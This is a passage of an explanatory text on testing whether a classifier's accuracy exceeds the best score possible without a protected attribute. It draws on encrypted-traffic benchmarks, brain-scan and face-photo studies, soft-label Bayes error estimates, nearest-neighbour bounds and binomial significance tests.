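Each packet also carries network addresses and port numbers, which identify the machines and often the service. *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists these fields as "strong identification information". Some researchers hide them from their classifiers, because a classifier that learns which address goes with which application in one dataset may fail on another network. The addresses and ports therefore serve as withheld metadata.

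*When Simple Model Just Works* (Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2025) calculated the plain ceiling for 15 classification tasks from 12 datasets. Flows with identical packet sequences often had different labels, and the ceilings ranged from 93.5% to 100%. For one dataset of encrypted web-address lookups, the ceiling was 98.79%. Other researchers had published an accuracy of 99.81% on that dataset, but their classifier used statistical summaries of each flow instead of the packet sequence, so the ceiling did not apply.

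On the same dataset, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training flow scored 98.66%. Many test flows had exact copies in the training data. When Jerabek and colleagues tested the classifier on traffic to servers that were absent from the training data, it scored only 79.61%, though the ceiling was still 98.59%. So a score just below the ceiling doesn't mean that a classifier has learned patterns that generalize.

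In September 2026, Huang and Yang published an audit of 14 benchmark entries and calculated balanced ceilings for those with enough released data. They grouped flows by protocol, number of packets, and the lengths and directions of the first 20 packets, leaving out timing, addresses and ports.

The ceilings depended strongly on where the labels came from. In some benchmarks, the creators ran one application at a time and gave its name to every flow they recorded during the session, including flows that contained no sign of the application. The ceilings ranged from 56% to 76% with these "inherited" labels, compared with 90% to almost 100% where the creators had separate evidence for each connection.

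Those benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Huang and Yang therefore labelled the same 73,373 web-browsing sessions in two ways. In each session, the browser had contacted a server other than the site it was visiting, such as one that supplies part of a page. When the label was the visited site, 11.4% of the sessions were in groups with conflicting labels, compared with 0.5% when the label was the contacted server.

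Their own collection of 85,732 connections shows how such conflicts arise. Of these, 31,403 carried no data, mostly because the connection attempt had failed. Labelling each connection by the site the browser was visiting gave many identical failures different labels, and the ceiling was only 38.5%. A low ceiling can therefore come from how people assigned the labels, even if the traffic contains plenty of information about the application.

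Huang and Yang then added more features to the grouping for ISCXVPN2016, a widely used benchmark with inherited labels. The task has 16 applications and 310,242 flows:

| Permitted features | Groups | Balanced ceiling | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet lengths, directions, count and protocol | 6,813 | 56.0% | 36.7% |
| Also timing, in bins | 8,355 | 58.7% | 41.6% |
| Also other header fields | 10,511 | 61.4% | 43.4% |
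| Also addresses and ports | 239,708 | 95.9% | 49.4% |
| Also the first 256 bytes of content | 299,936 | 99.8% | 54.2% |

Almost all of the ceiling's rise from 56% to 96% comes when the addresses and ports are added. That step raises the ceiling by 34.5 points, but it raises the balanced accuracy of a classifier that copies the most similar training flow (last column) by only 6 points. Much of the ceiling's increase may therefore come from the new fields splitting up the groups rather than revealing the application.

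### Three published scores

Huang and Yang also compared three published scores on ISCXVPN2016 with these ceilings. Each score could be made to look as if it exceeded a ceiling, but none was sound evidence that a classifier had used something outside its declared inputs.

In *ET-BERT*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the bytes inside packets after removing the addresses and ports. They averaged their measures over the applications, so the balanced ceiling is the right comparison. Their average recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy, was 99.38%, below the balanced ceiling of 99.80%. Their reported accuracy of 99.62% is higher than the plain ceiling of 99.19% with packet content included, but that ceiling doesn't apply to measures averaged over applications.

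This comparison shows no violation but doesn't rule one out. Lin and colleagues tested on a sample with at most 5,000 packets per application, while Huang and Yang counted whole flows from the full dataset. The ceiling also included addresses and ports among the inputs, because each step in the table keeps the features from the steps above. The ceiling for the inputs the network actually had may be lower.

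The second score came from Yu and colleagues (2024), who reported 98.74% when classifying single packets by their headers, without addresses, ports or content. The plain ceiling for such headers was 46.4%, 52 points lower, but it was calculated for flows rather than single packets. When Huang and Yang reconstructed the set of packets as well as they could, the ceiling rose to 90.4%.

An excess of more than 8 points remained, and the likely explanation is the TCP sequence numbers, which Yu and colleagues had declared as an input. TCP, a common internet protocol, numbers the data it sends, so packets from the same connection carry numbers in the same range. If packets from one connection are in both the training and the test data, a classifier can use these numbers to match them and copy the label. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, show how much such splits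 can affect accuracy. They tested several traffic classifiers on a task with 120 websites, and accuracy barely reached 40% once all packets from a connection were on the same side of the split.

The third score is for Pcap-Encoder, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues' own classifier, which they designed to extract information from packet headers only. It scored 83.5%, about one point above the plain ceiling of 82.4% for headers with addresses and ports. But Pcap-Encoder takes in the raw packet, and if the packet's content counts as an input, the ceiling is well above 83.5%. Huang and Yang called this case indeterminate.

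In all three cases, it was hard to match the ceiling to the rows, accuracy measure or inputs behind the score. Published papers often leave out some of this information, but someone auditing their own classifier should have all of it.

### Rows that are nearly unique

The main weakness of the count is that it treats every row without duplicates as correctly predicted. Because the best rule is chosen after seeing the labels, small groups make the ceiling too high as an estimate for new cases. If the labels were fair coin tosses, no predictor could average more than 50% accuracy on new cases. But the counted ceiling would average 54% with groups of 100 rows, 62% with groups of ten, 75% with pairs, and 100% if every row were unique.

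The four-case example from Rastegarpanah and colleagues, in which either feature alone allows 75% accuracy and both together allow 100%, has this problem. No two of the cases have the same values for both features, so the count would give 100% whatever the labels were. They treat their dataset as the whole population, so the figure is correct for those four cases, but it doesn't show what accuracy is possible on a fifth. Likewise, adding exact dates of birth to the 100 job applications would probably make every applicant unique. The ceiling would then be 100%, and even a classifier that relied heavily on sex could not exceed it.

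Dividing the number of groups by the number of rows quickly shows how much of a ceiling comes from small groups. Every group contributes at least one right answer, so the plain ceiling can't be lower than this ratio. For ISCXVPN2016 with addresses and ports, the ratio is 239,708 out of 310,242, or 77.3%. The actual plain ceiling is 82.4%, so most of it would remain even if the labels were random. Adding the first 256 bytes of content raises the minimum to 96.7%. With only packet lengths, directions, count and protocol, the minimum is 2.2%.

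Port numbers contribute to this because a computer usually picks a temporary one for each new connection, so two flows from the same application can be identical in every other way and still fall into different groups. Huang and Yang point out that a nearly unique random value would raise the ceiling in the same way, so the jump to 96% is not by itself evidence of a signal that would carry over to new traffic.

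Auditors can also shuffle the labels among the rows and count the ceiling again. If it is nearly as high with shuffled labels, the original ceiling is little evidence of how well the permitted features predict the labels. Huang and Yang used 99 such shuffles as a baseline for comparing how much the labels conflict in different benchmarks.

Leaving out the unique rows can help. The bound is exact for any set of rows, so the auditor can apply it to only the rows that have duplicates. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 rows are unique and the other 200 form 100 identical pairs, each with one positive and one negative label. The overall ceiling is 90%. A classifier that gets 600 of the unique rows and 150 of the paired rows right scores 75% overall, which is below that ceiling. But it also scores 75% on the paired rows, where the ceiling is 50%, so it must have distinguished the two rows in at least 50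 of the pairs. This method works only if the data contain enough duplicates, and the result applies only to the duplicated rows.

### Coarser features and false alarms

Another way to get larger groups is to make the features coarser, for example by replacing exact years of experience with bands. This lowers the ceiling, but it can cause a false alarm if the classifier still receives the exact values.

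Suppose pattern P includes everyone with five to nine years of experience. The company hired 25 of the 30 applicants who had at least eight years, and 5 of the 35 who had less. These are the same counts as in the split by sex, but here sex plays no part. A classifier that receives the exact number of years can reach 80% from experience alone. An auditor who groups applicants by experience band gets a ceiling of 60% and could easily blame the classifier's extra accuracy on sex.

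The effect can be just as large in real data. For CipherSpectrum, a benchmark of 123,000 browsing sessions, Huang and Yang calculated a balanced ceiling of 62.9% from the lengths of the first five packets and 99.8% from the first twenty. A classifier that reads twenty packets and scores 90% would be far above the first ceiling without using any addresses. Part of the rise between the ceilings comes from smaller groups, since about two-thirds of the sessions are unique when grouped by twenty packets. But the auditor can't tell from the two ceilings how much of the rise is real signal.

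Exact times cause a similar problem because they are nearly unique. Huang and Yang put them into bins, which raised the ceiling for one malware benchmark from 75.9% to 82.1%. A classifier that receives exact times could exceed that figure, but grouping rows by exact times would push the ceiling towards 100%.

The safest solution is to give the classifier the coarse values too, for example by replacing each applicant's exact experience with the middle of its band. The finer values then can't explain a score above the ceiling. However, the classifier may become less accurate, which makes it easier to miss a real use of sex. If the auditor can't change the inputs, they have to group rows by the exact values, even if that leaves only a few duplicates to test.

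## Estimating the ceiling on real data about people

Every brain scan or photograph of a person is unique, so the auditor cannot get a useful ceiling by counting. Nobody knows the distribution that produced the data, so the auditor cannot calculate the ceiling either and has to estimate it.

If the estimate of the blind ceiling is too high, the auditor may miss a classifier that uses the protected attribute, and if it is too low, the auditor may accuse one that doesn't. To support an accusation, the auditor therefore needs an upper bound on the ceiling, but several of the most natural estimates are lower bounds.

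### Choosing the legitimate signal

The synthetic images had separate spots for the legitimate signal and the protected attribute, but in a person the same tissue can carry both. Zhao and colleagues mapped which parts of a brain scan their HIV classifiers relied on. The ordinary network relied mainly on areas near the ventricles and cerebellum, which change as people age. The network trained to discard age relied more on strips of cortex that other studies link to HIV. But because HIV speeds up ageing, some of the changes near the ventricles may still be legitimate evidence of HIV.

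Zhao and colleagues used only the healthy controls as a reference when they trained the corrected network to discard age. In effect, they defined normal ageing as whatever varies with age in healthy people and barred the network from using it. That definition is reasonable, but others are possible.

A choice like this can change the results considerably. The same researchers trained networks to identify sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The girls were further through puberty, averaging 3.41 on a self-assessed scale compared with 2.86 for the boys, so puberty was a confounder. This time either sex could serve as the reference group for learning what puberty looks like. The balanced accuracies were:

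| Network | All scans | Scans matched for puberty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Corrected, boys as reference | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Corrected, girls as reference | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Corrected, both sexes as reference | 83.0% | 83.3% |

Zhao and colleagues reasonably favour the version based on boys, because the boys covered the full range of puberty scores and few girls had low ones. Still, an auditor who treated a corrected network's accuracy as the ceiling could get anything from 83.0% to 88.8%, depending on the reference group.

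Declaring which features belong to the label is easier when the protected attribute has no real connection to it. Adeli and colleagues call an association of this kind *dataset bias*. Their example is skin shade and sex, which are associated in a collection of photographs only if the collection is uneven. They use *task bias* for a connection that exists in the world, such as the one between age and many diseases. In those cases, the auditor needs medical knowledge to decide which features belong to the disease.

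The choice is also partly normative. Career gaps, for example, are more common among women. Whether an employer may count them against an applicant is a question of ethics and law, which an analysis of past hiring decisions can't answer. If people reasonably disagree, the auditor can estimate a ceiling for each defensible declaration. Permitting more features never lowers the true ceiling, so a score above the ceiling for the most permissive declaration is the hardest to explain without the protected attribute.

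### Averaging soft labels

A soft label is the probability that a case belongs to the positive class, such as a 90% chance that a patient is ill. Since the two-class Bayes error is the average probability of the less likely class, Ishida and colleagues estimate it directly from the soft labels $p_i$ of *n* cases:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(p_i,\, 1-p_i).$$

The estimated ceiling is $1-\hat\beta$, where $\hat\beta$ is the average of the smaller of each person's two class probabilities. For four patients with soft labels of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the smaller probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the estimated ceiling is 80%.

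The calculation doesn't use the scans, so a hospital could supply doctors' confidence ratings without sharing patients' images. If the soft labels are exact, Ishida and colleagues' error bound implies that an estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen cases has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.2 percentage points of the truth. With 10,000 cases, that margin falls to 0.7 points.

Exact probabilities are rarely available, so researchers often ask several people to label each case and use the share who choose the positive class. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that if the votes are independent draws from the true probabilities, the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is on average no higher than the true value. The ceiling therefore tends to be too high, which makes the test less likely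 to conclude wrongly that a classifier uses the attribute. For example, if two annotators label a case that is truly 50–50, they agree by chance half the time, and the case then looks certain. On average, the case adds 0.25 to the estimated Bayes error instead of 0.5, before averaging over cases. With only one annotator per case, every case looks certain and the ceiling is always 100%.

More annotators reduce this bias, quickly for clear cases and slowly for those near 50–50. Ushio and colleagues calculated its maximum size for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. The estimate could be too low by at most 0.28 percentage points, whereas the earlier formula from Ishida and colleagues gave a maximum error of more than 55 points.

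### When annotators are too unsure

Annotators can also be systematically less certain than they should be, which makes the estimated ceiling too low. Ishida and colleagues ran into this problem with the same photographs. They grouped the ten categories into two classes in four ways, and each time a network called the Vision Transformer had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes error, which in theory is the lowest any classifier can reach.

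They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test images. They tested it on a version of the test set without near-copies of training images, and then on a new test set. The network made more errors on the new set but still beat the supposed limit.

The more likely explanation was a mismatch between two sets of labels. The creators of CIFAR-10 had found the photographs by searching for words such as "cat", then shrunk them to 32×32 pixels. The annotators who supplied the soft labels saw only the shrunken images and were often unsure. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from these annotators' votes, its error rate was about equal to or slightly above the estimated Bayes error.

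In an audit, this result might have led to the false conclusion that the network used a protected attribute. The network had predicted the original labels from small images, so those images contained information that the annotators failed to use. The same could happen in medicine, where networks can recognise things in a scan that radiologists can't. Human uncertainty is a guide to the ceiling only if people extract nearly all the information in the permitted signal.

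Calibration can partly correct for underconfident annotators. Soft labels are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases labelled 0.7 turn out to be positive. But Ushio and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated labels can give the wrong ceiling. Suppose half of all cases are positive and the best possible predictor could classify every case correctly. Labelling every case 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would imply a ceiling of 50% when the true ceiling is 100%.

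This kind of error is dangerous because it can make the estimated ceiling too low. If soft labels are perfectly calibrated, the estimated ceiling equals the accuracy of a predictor that predicts "positive" whenever the soft label is above 0.5. When the soft labels depend only on the permitted signal, that predictor is attribute-blind, so its accuracy can't exceed the true blind ceiling and may be far below it.

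Ushio and colleagues recommend *isotonic calibration*, which keeps the order of the soft labels but replaces their values:

1. Sort the cases from the lowest soft label to the highest.
2. Find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and is closest, in squared error, to the recorded labels of 0 and 1.
3. Use these new probabilities in the formula above.

If the recorded labels of four sorted cases are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the new probabilities are 0, ½, ½ and 1, and the estimated ceiling is 75%. With enough cases, the estimate converges on the true ceiling as long as the annotators rank the cases correctly, even if their stated probabilities are wrong. If they rank the cases badly, the estimate can still be too low.

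To compare calibration methods on real data, Ushio and colleagues added known amounts of noise to the labels and checked whether each estimate changed as it should. Isotonic calibration and *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most of the six datasets. Sorting the soft labels into bins worked well only with a suitable number of bins. With 25 bins, for example, the estimated Bayes error for one collection of clothing photographs was well above the error rate of an actual network. These results are all for two classes, and the researchers leave extending them to more classes for future work.

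### When annotators see the protected attribute

Even perfect soft labels give the ceiling only for the information they reflect. A radiologist who looks at a whole scan sees signs of age as well as disease, and may use both. Labels made using both give an estimate of the full ceiling, rather than the ceiling for a predictor blind to age.

In the invented example of 1,000 patients, a spot on the scan means illness in younger patients and health in the 100 oldest. An annotator who sees the whole scan would give younger patients soft labels of 8/9 or 1/9 and would label the oldest with certainty. The estimated Bayes error is then 0.9 × 1/9 = 10%, which gives an estimated ceiling of 90%, but the best predictor blind to age reaches only 80%. A classifier that used age to score 90% would therefore pass the test.

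This mistake hides the use of the protected attribute that the auditor is looking for, though it doesn't lead to false accusations. One remedy is to show annotators only the permitted part of the input. That is feasible for a résumé with the name removed, but much harder for a brain scan, because age affects so much of the image.

Another remedy is to average the soft labels of everyone with the same permitted signal before taking the smaller probability. Among the 500 patients with a spot, 450 have a soft label of 8/9 and 50 have a soft label of 0, so the average is 0.8. The same calculation for patients without a spot gives 0.2, so the estimated ceiling is 80%, which is correct. However, the auditor must know the permitted signal for every patient, and an auditor who knows it for enough patients could use the recorded diagnoses instead of soft labels.

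Sometimes the soft labels already depend only on a plausible legitimate signal. Ishida and colleagues studied ICLR, a machine learning conference where reviewers score each paper before the organisers accept or reject it. They averaged each paper's scores, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used Platt scaling to turn the averages into probabilities of acceptance. They estimated a Bayes error of 8.0% for 2023.

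Suppose an auditor treats the average score as legitimate and the authors' institutions as off limits. The blind ceiling, which is the best accuracy a program could reach by predicting the decisions from the average score alone, is then about 92%. A program that scored 97% probably used something besides the average score, but that might be the text of the reviews rather than the institutions. The estimate also assumes that the S-shaped curve fits the real decisions.

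### Nearest neighbours

Without soft labels, the auditor can predict each case's label by copying the label of its nearest neighbour, the most similar other case. To estimate the blind ceiling, the auditor must measure similarity using only the permitted features.

With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour would be almost identical to the case itself and have the same probability *p* of being positive. Their two labels would then be like independent draws, which differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart used this idea to relate the nearest-neighbour error *e* to the Bayes error *β*. For two classes,

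$$\beta \le e \le 2\beta(1-\beta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2e}}{2} \le \beta \le e.$$

If the nearest-neighbour error is 25%, the Bayes error is between 14.6% and 25%, and the ceiling is between 75% and 85.4%. The ceiling is 75% if half of the cases are equally likely to belong to either class and the rest are certain. It is 85.4% if every case has an 85.4% chance of belonging to its likelier class. An auditor who knows only the nearest-neighbour error must use the upper figure, so an accuracy of 80% would not be evidence that a classifier uses the protected attribute.

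Real datasets are finite, so a case's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, which usually makes the nearest-neighbour error larger and the estimated ceiling too low. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, measured the problem on artificial data with known Bayes errors, running at least 2,500 simulations for each setting. To keep 95% of an estimator's errors within a range less than five percentage points wide, they needed at least 1,000 cases per class, and 2,500 with only four features.

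Wheat and colleagues found that methods based on nearest neighbours were generally the most accurate of those they tested, but the formula for the lowest possible Bayes error could still give values that were too high. In one setting with 20 features and 1,000 cases per class, its values were up to 5 points above the true error, even after they set aside the most extreme 5% of runs. This would make the ceiling up to 5 points too low. The HIV study had only 122 patients, and each scan had more than 260,000 points. An auditor would have to reduce such scans to a few permitted measurements before this method could be useful.

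*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) calculates limits on the best achievable error for one fixed dataset, without assuming that the cases are a random sample. But the limits depend on a chosen distance measure and a threshold, and they cover only certain kinds of predictor, including continuous ones.

### Using a trained model as the ceiling

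If an auditor trains the best model they can on the permitted features, its accuracy on new cases is a lower bound on the ceiling, because a better model might exist. Zhao and colleagues, for example, also trained a traditional classifier on 298 measurements of brain regions. It had a balanced accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary network that took in whole scans. An auditor who permitted only those measurements and took 69.5% as the ceiling would conclude that the network had used something else, but the traditional classifier may have missed some of the information in the measurements.

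Using a network's predicted probabilities tends to cause the opposite error, a ceiling that is too high. Ishida and colleagues entered such probabilities in the soft-label formula and usually got a Bayes error that was too low, which they attribute to overconfidence.

When the permitted features take a limited number of values, the auditor can estimate the ceiling from above and below. Counting identical rows tends to give too high a ceiling. Chernoff, Lo and colleagues (2017) show in *Estimating the theoretical error rate for prediction* that the rule behind that count falls short of the true ceiling when the auditor scores it on new data. The higher estimate is a safer basis for an accusation, although chance can still push it below the true ceiling in a particular sample.

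The higher figure is close to the truth when every value is common. Chernoff and colleagues calculated the bias for a value five times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, with 500 people in each group. The estimate of that value's contribution to the error is too low by less than 0.1% when about ten ill people are expected to have the value, but by 55% when the expected number is 0.625.

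### When accuracy falls after correction

Researchers studying real scans and photographs generally compared the accuracy and dcor² of an ordinary network with those of networks corrected for the attribute, instead of using a ceiling.

The largest of these studies of adolescents comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained networks to identify sex from 10,686 brain scans. Girls were again further through puberty than boys. The table shows accuracy and the dcor² between each network's features and the puberty scores:

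| Network | Accuracy | dcor², boys | dcor², girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Method of Lu and colleagues | 87.6% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Method of Vento and colleagues | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Method of Shah and colleagues | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Correction of the pixels before training | 84.9% | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| BR-Net | 81.6% | 0.013 | 0.015 |

The ordinary network was more accurate than Shah and colleagues' corrected network, which they attribute to the ordinary network's use of puberty. They have some evidence for this, since the ordinary network relied on the cerebellum, the region most affected by puberty in this study, and the corrected network did not.

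But the fall from 86.9% to 85.1% does not establish this by itself. If the corrected network ignored puberty completely, the blind ceiling is at least 85.1%. It might be 86%, which the ordinary network exceeded, or 90%, which it did not. Puberty also changes boys' and girls' brains in different ways, so correcting for it may remove real sex differences that the auditor would permit.

The other methods make the fall harder to interpret. They all started with the same task and scans, but their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of more than 5 points to a small gain. If a change in accuracy measured how much the ordinary network had relied on puberty, these results should be closer together. BR-Net lost the most accuracy, yet among boys its features depended on puberty as much as the ordinary network's did.

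A correction can also lower a network's accuracy without making it less dependent on the confounder. Shah and colleagues showed this with 10,015 images of skin lesions, which the networks had to sort into seven diagnoses. Age was the confounder, and the training images came in five stages, from younger patients to older ones. The ordinary network was 71.0% accurate, with a dcor² of 0.086 between its features and age. Applying their correction only near the end of the network gave 69.2% accuracy and a dcor² of 0.048. When they also applied it after every attention layer, where the network combines information from different parts of the image, accuracy fell to 55.0% and dcor² was 0.093, no lower than in the ordinary network.

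Lu and colleagues acknowledged a similar ambiguity when they trained a network to recognise human actions in videos while ignoring the scene. Average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks the right actions, fell from 42.4% to 40.3%. They wrote that the correction might have stopped the network from "cheating" or might have removed useful features. Scene features can be useful because a swimming pool, for example, is fairly good evidence that someone is swimming.

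### When accuracy rises after correction

A rise in accuracy also does not show that the original network ignored the attribute. In the HIV study, accuracy rose after correction for age, even though the original network's features revealed age. The gain on the whole group could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but the larger gain on the age-matched subset was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

A rise in accuracy also does not show that the new network uses the attribute less. Adeli and colleagues compared BR-Net on the same scans with a network that learned to predict both HIV and age. Both networks improved on the ordinary network's accuracy, reaching 74.2%. The dcor² between the features and age was 0.21 for the ordinary network, but it fell to 0.05 for BR-Net and rose to 0.47 for the network that also predicted age.

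Photographs of faces show the same pattern. Lu and colleagues trained networks to classify 1,253 faces as male or female, with skin shade as the attribute to ignore. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, where darker faces are underrepresented. Their correction raised balanced accuracy from 93.4% to 95.1%, with the largest gain on the darkest of six shades, from 87.6% to 91.0%. The average dcor² between the features and skin shade fell from 0.10 to 0.07, though it fell only for women (from 0.14 to 0.06) and rose for men (from 0.05 to 0.08).

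In tests by Adeli and colleagues on the same photographs, accuracy improved when dependence on shade (measured by dcor²) fell, when it stayed the same and when it rose. In one type of network, BR-Net raised accuracy from 90.7% to 94.1% and lowered dcor² from 0.29 to 0.23. Training that network to predict shade as well as sex raised accuracy almost as much, to 94.0%, but left dcor² at 0.29. In another type of network, a competing correction raised accuracy from 94.1% to 95.8% and increased dcor² from 0.17 to 0.32.

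Accuracy can rise in these ways because the ordinary networks did not make the best use of the legitimate signal. If Lu and colleagues' corrected network ignored skin shade, the blind ceiling was at least 95.1%, and their ordinary network was below it at 93.4%. An auditor comparing the two would have found nothing suspicious, even though the ordinary network was 95.2% accurate on the lightest faces and only 87.6% accurate on the darkest.

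## Deciding whether a score is really above the ceiling

A classifier that ignores the protected attribute can beat the blind ceiling by luck when the ceiling describes a population and the score comes from a sample, so the auditor needs a statistical test. If the ceiling is instead calculated from the test rows themselves, no deterministic blind classifier can exceed it.

### The binomial test

Suppose a blind classifier has a true accuracy of exactly *c*, the ceiling. On *n* independent test cases, its number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, as if each case were the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability *c*. The chance of getting *x* or more right is

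$$p = \sum_{j=x}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, c^{\,j} (1-c)^{n-j}.$$

If this p-value is at most 5%, the auditor concludes that the classifier is not blind. A blind classifier with a true accuracy below *c* is even less likely to get *x* or more right, so the auditor wrongly concludes that a blind classifier is not blind at most 5% of the time. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same test to compare a score with random guessing.

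On the synthetic images, where the ceiling is 83.3%, a network that gets 172 of 200 new images right scores 86%. A blind network at the ceiling would do at least as well 18% of the time. If the network gets 1,720 of 2,000 images right, it also scores 86%, but the chance of a blind network matching that is less than one in 1,000. The table shows how many right answers the test requires, and how often a network with a true accuracy of 86% would reach that number:

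| Test images | Right answers required | As a score | Chance of detecting a true accuracy of 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 24% |
| 500 | 431 | 86.2% | 48% |
| 1,150 | 980 | 85.2% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 1,695 | 84.8% | 95% |

People often approximate the binomial distribution with a normal curve, which gives slightly lower thresholds (87.7% for 200 images and 84.7% for 2,000). The exact calculation is safer and easy to do on a computer. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) shows that another approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, can overstate the evidence when the sample is small or the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

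The last column of the table is the test's power. For a true accuracy *r*, the number of cases that gives 80% power is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{c(1-c)} + 0.842\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r-c}\right)^2.$$

For *r* = 86%, this is about 1,150 images. Only 53 images are needed to detect a network that makes full use of $\sigma_B$ and reaches 94.4%. With fewer than 17 images, even a perfect score would not be significant.

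An auditor who knows $\sigma_A$ for each test image can do better by scoring only the images where it is ambiguous. The ceiling on those images is 50%. A network that scores 86% overall and gets every clear image right must score 58% on the ambiguous ones. Detecting that difference from 50% takes about 240 ambiguous images, which is the average number in a test set of 720.

All these figures assume that the classifier was final before testing and that the auditor drew the test cases independently from the population the ceiling describes. That description includes the class proportions, so an auditor whose test set has a different mix of classes has to recalculate the ceiling for that mix before comparing it with the score. The ceiling and the score also have to use the same measure of accuracy.

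### Why training accuracy doesn't count

A blind network can beat the ceiling on its training cases by memorising their labels. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), Attri and Guth gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels from ten classes, so no predictor could average more than 10% accuracy on new photographs. Their 20 networks learned the training labels almost perfectly but stayed near chance on new photographs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories.

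On the synthetic images, a blind network that memorised two-thirds of the ambiguous training images and guessed the rest would score 94.4% on the training set. That equals the full ceiling, so the training score could not distinguish this network from one that uses $\sigma_B$.

Test data can also influence a model indirectly. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with random labels in which the researcher picks the most predictive features using all the data before splitting it for testing. The measured accuracy is 93.3%, although no predictor's true accuracy can exceed 50%. When the researcher picks features using only the training part of each split, the measured accuracy falls to 51.7%.

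Pretraining can also expose a classifier to the test data. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested disease classifiers built on existing networks in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. One of these networks, RAD-DINO, had already trained on 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images, though without the disease labels. Another had trained on labelled data from the same collections. An auditor therefore has to check the pretraining data as well as the final training set.

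### Choosing the best of many models

A test set also stops being a fair test once someone uses it to choose a model. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, a team compares 50 models on the same 200 cases. If every model has a true accuracy of 86% and the models' errors are independent, the best one will score 91.2% on average. In the example, the winner scores 92.0% on the cases used to choose it and 86.0% on 200 new ones.

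The same thing can happen with a ceiling. If 50 blind networks have a true accuracy of 83.3% and make independent errors, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets 176 or more of 200 images right and so appears to use the protected attribute.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of models. For 50 models, each must pass at the 0.1% level, which requires 183 correct answers out of 200, or 91.5%. The correction works even if the models make similar errors, but it makes small excesses over the ceiling very hard to detect. A network with a true accuracy of 86% would pass only about 1% of the time. It's usually better to choose the model on one test set and then test it once on fresh data, where the ordinary threshold applies.

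Correction is harder when developers adjust their models after seeing each score, because the choice of the next model then depends on the test data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies how large a test set must be to keep reports of the best score so far accurate. The required size grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed, but it can grow with the square root of the number of submissions if the number of criteria also grows logarithmically.

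In practice, reusing a test set often does less damage than the worst case suggests. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data, using 36,000 trained models. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings. On the image benchmarks, tuning on the test set raised scores by roughly half the standard deviation between runs and barely changed how the models ranked.

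A small inflation in a score matters more when the auditor compares the score with a fixed ceiling. If a blind classifier performed at the ceiling and reuse raised its score by half a standard error, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 13%.

### Several images of the same person

Medical datasets often contain several images of each patient, which can cause two problems. The first is leakage between the training and test data, which splitting the data by person prevents. Using recordings of brain activity, Baygin and colleagues got 97.0% accuracy when the same people were in both the training and test data, but 71.0% when the test people were new.

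The second problem remains even when everyone in the test set is new. A classifier that gets one image of a patient right will probably get the others right too, so ten images of one patient provide less evidence than single images of ten patients. Suppose a test set has ten images of each of 200 patients, and a blind classifier at the 83.3% ceiling always gets either all or none of a patient's images right. An auditor who treats the 2,000 images as independent would use the 84.8% threshold and raise a false alarm 30% of the time. The correct threshold is 88.0%, the one for 200 cases.

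Real images of a person are usually less closely related than that. If correctness on two images of the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 images would give about as much information as 364 independent ones, and the threshold would be about 86.5%.

The simplest remedy is to pick one image per person at random and use the binomial test on those. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) suggests another cautious option, which is to keep all the measurements but use the number of patients as the sample size. A third option is to resample whole patients, a form of the *bootstrap*, as in *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark based on health records. Adapted to the ceiling test, the procedure is:

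1. Draw people at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the images of each person drawn and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and find the value that only 5% of the results fall below.

If that value is above the ceiling, the auditor concludes that the excess is unlikely to be luck. Lotfinia and colleagues also resampled by patient, keeping each patient's images together, and corrected for the number of models they tested.

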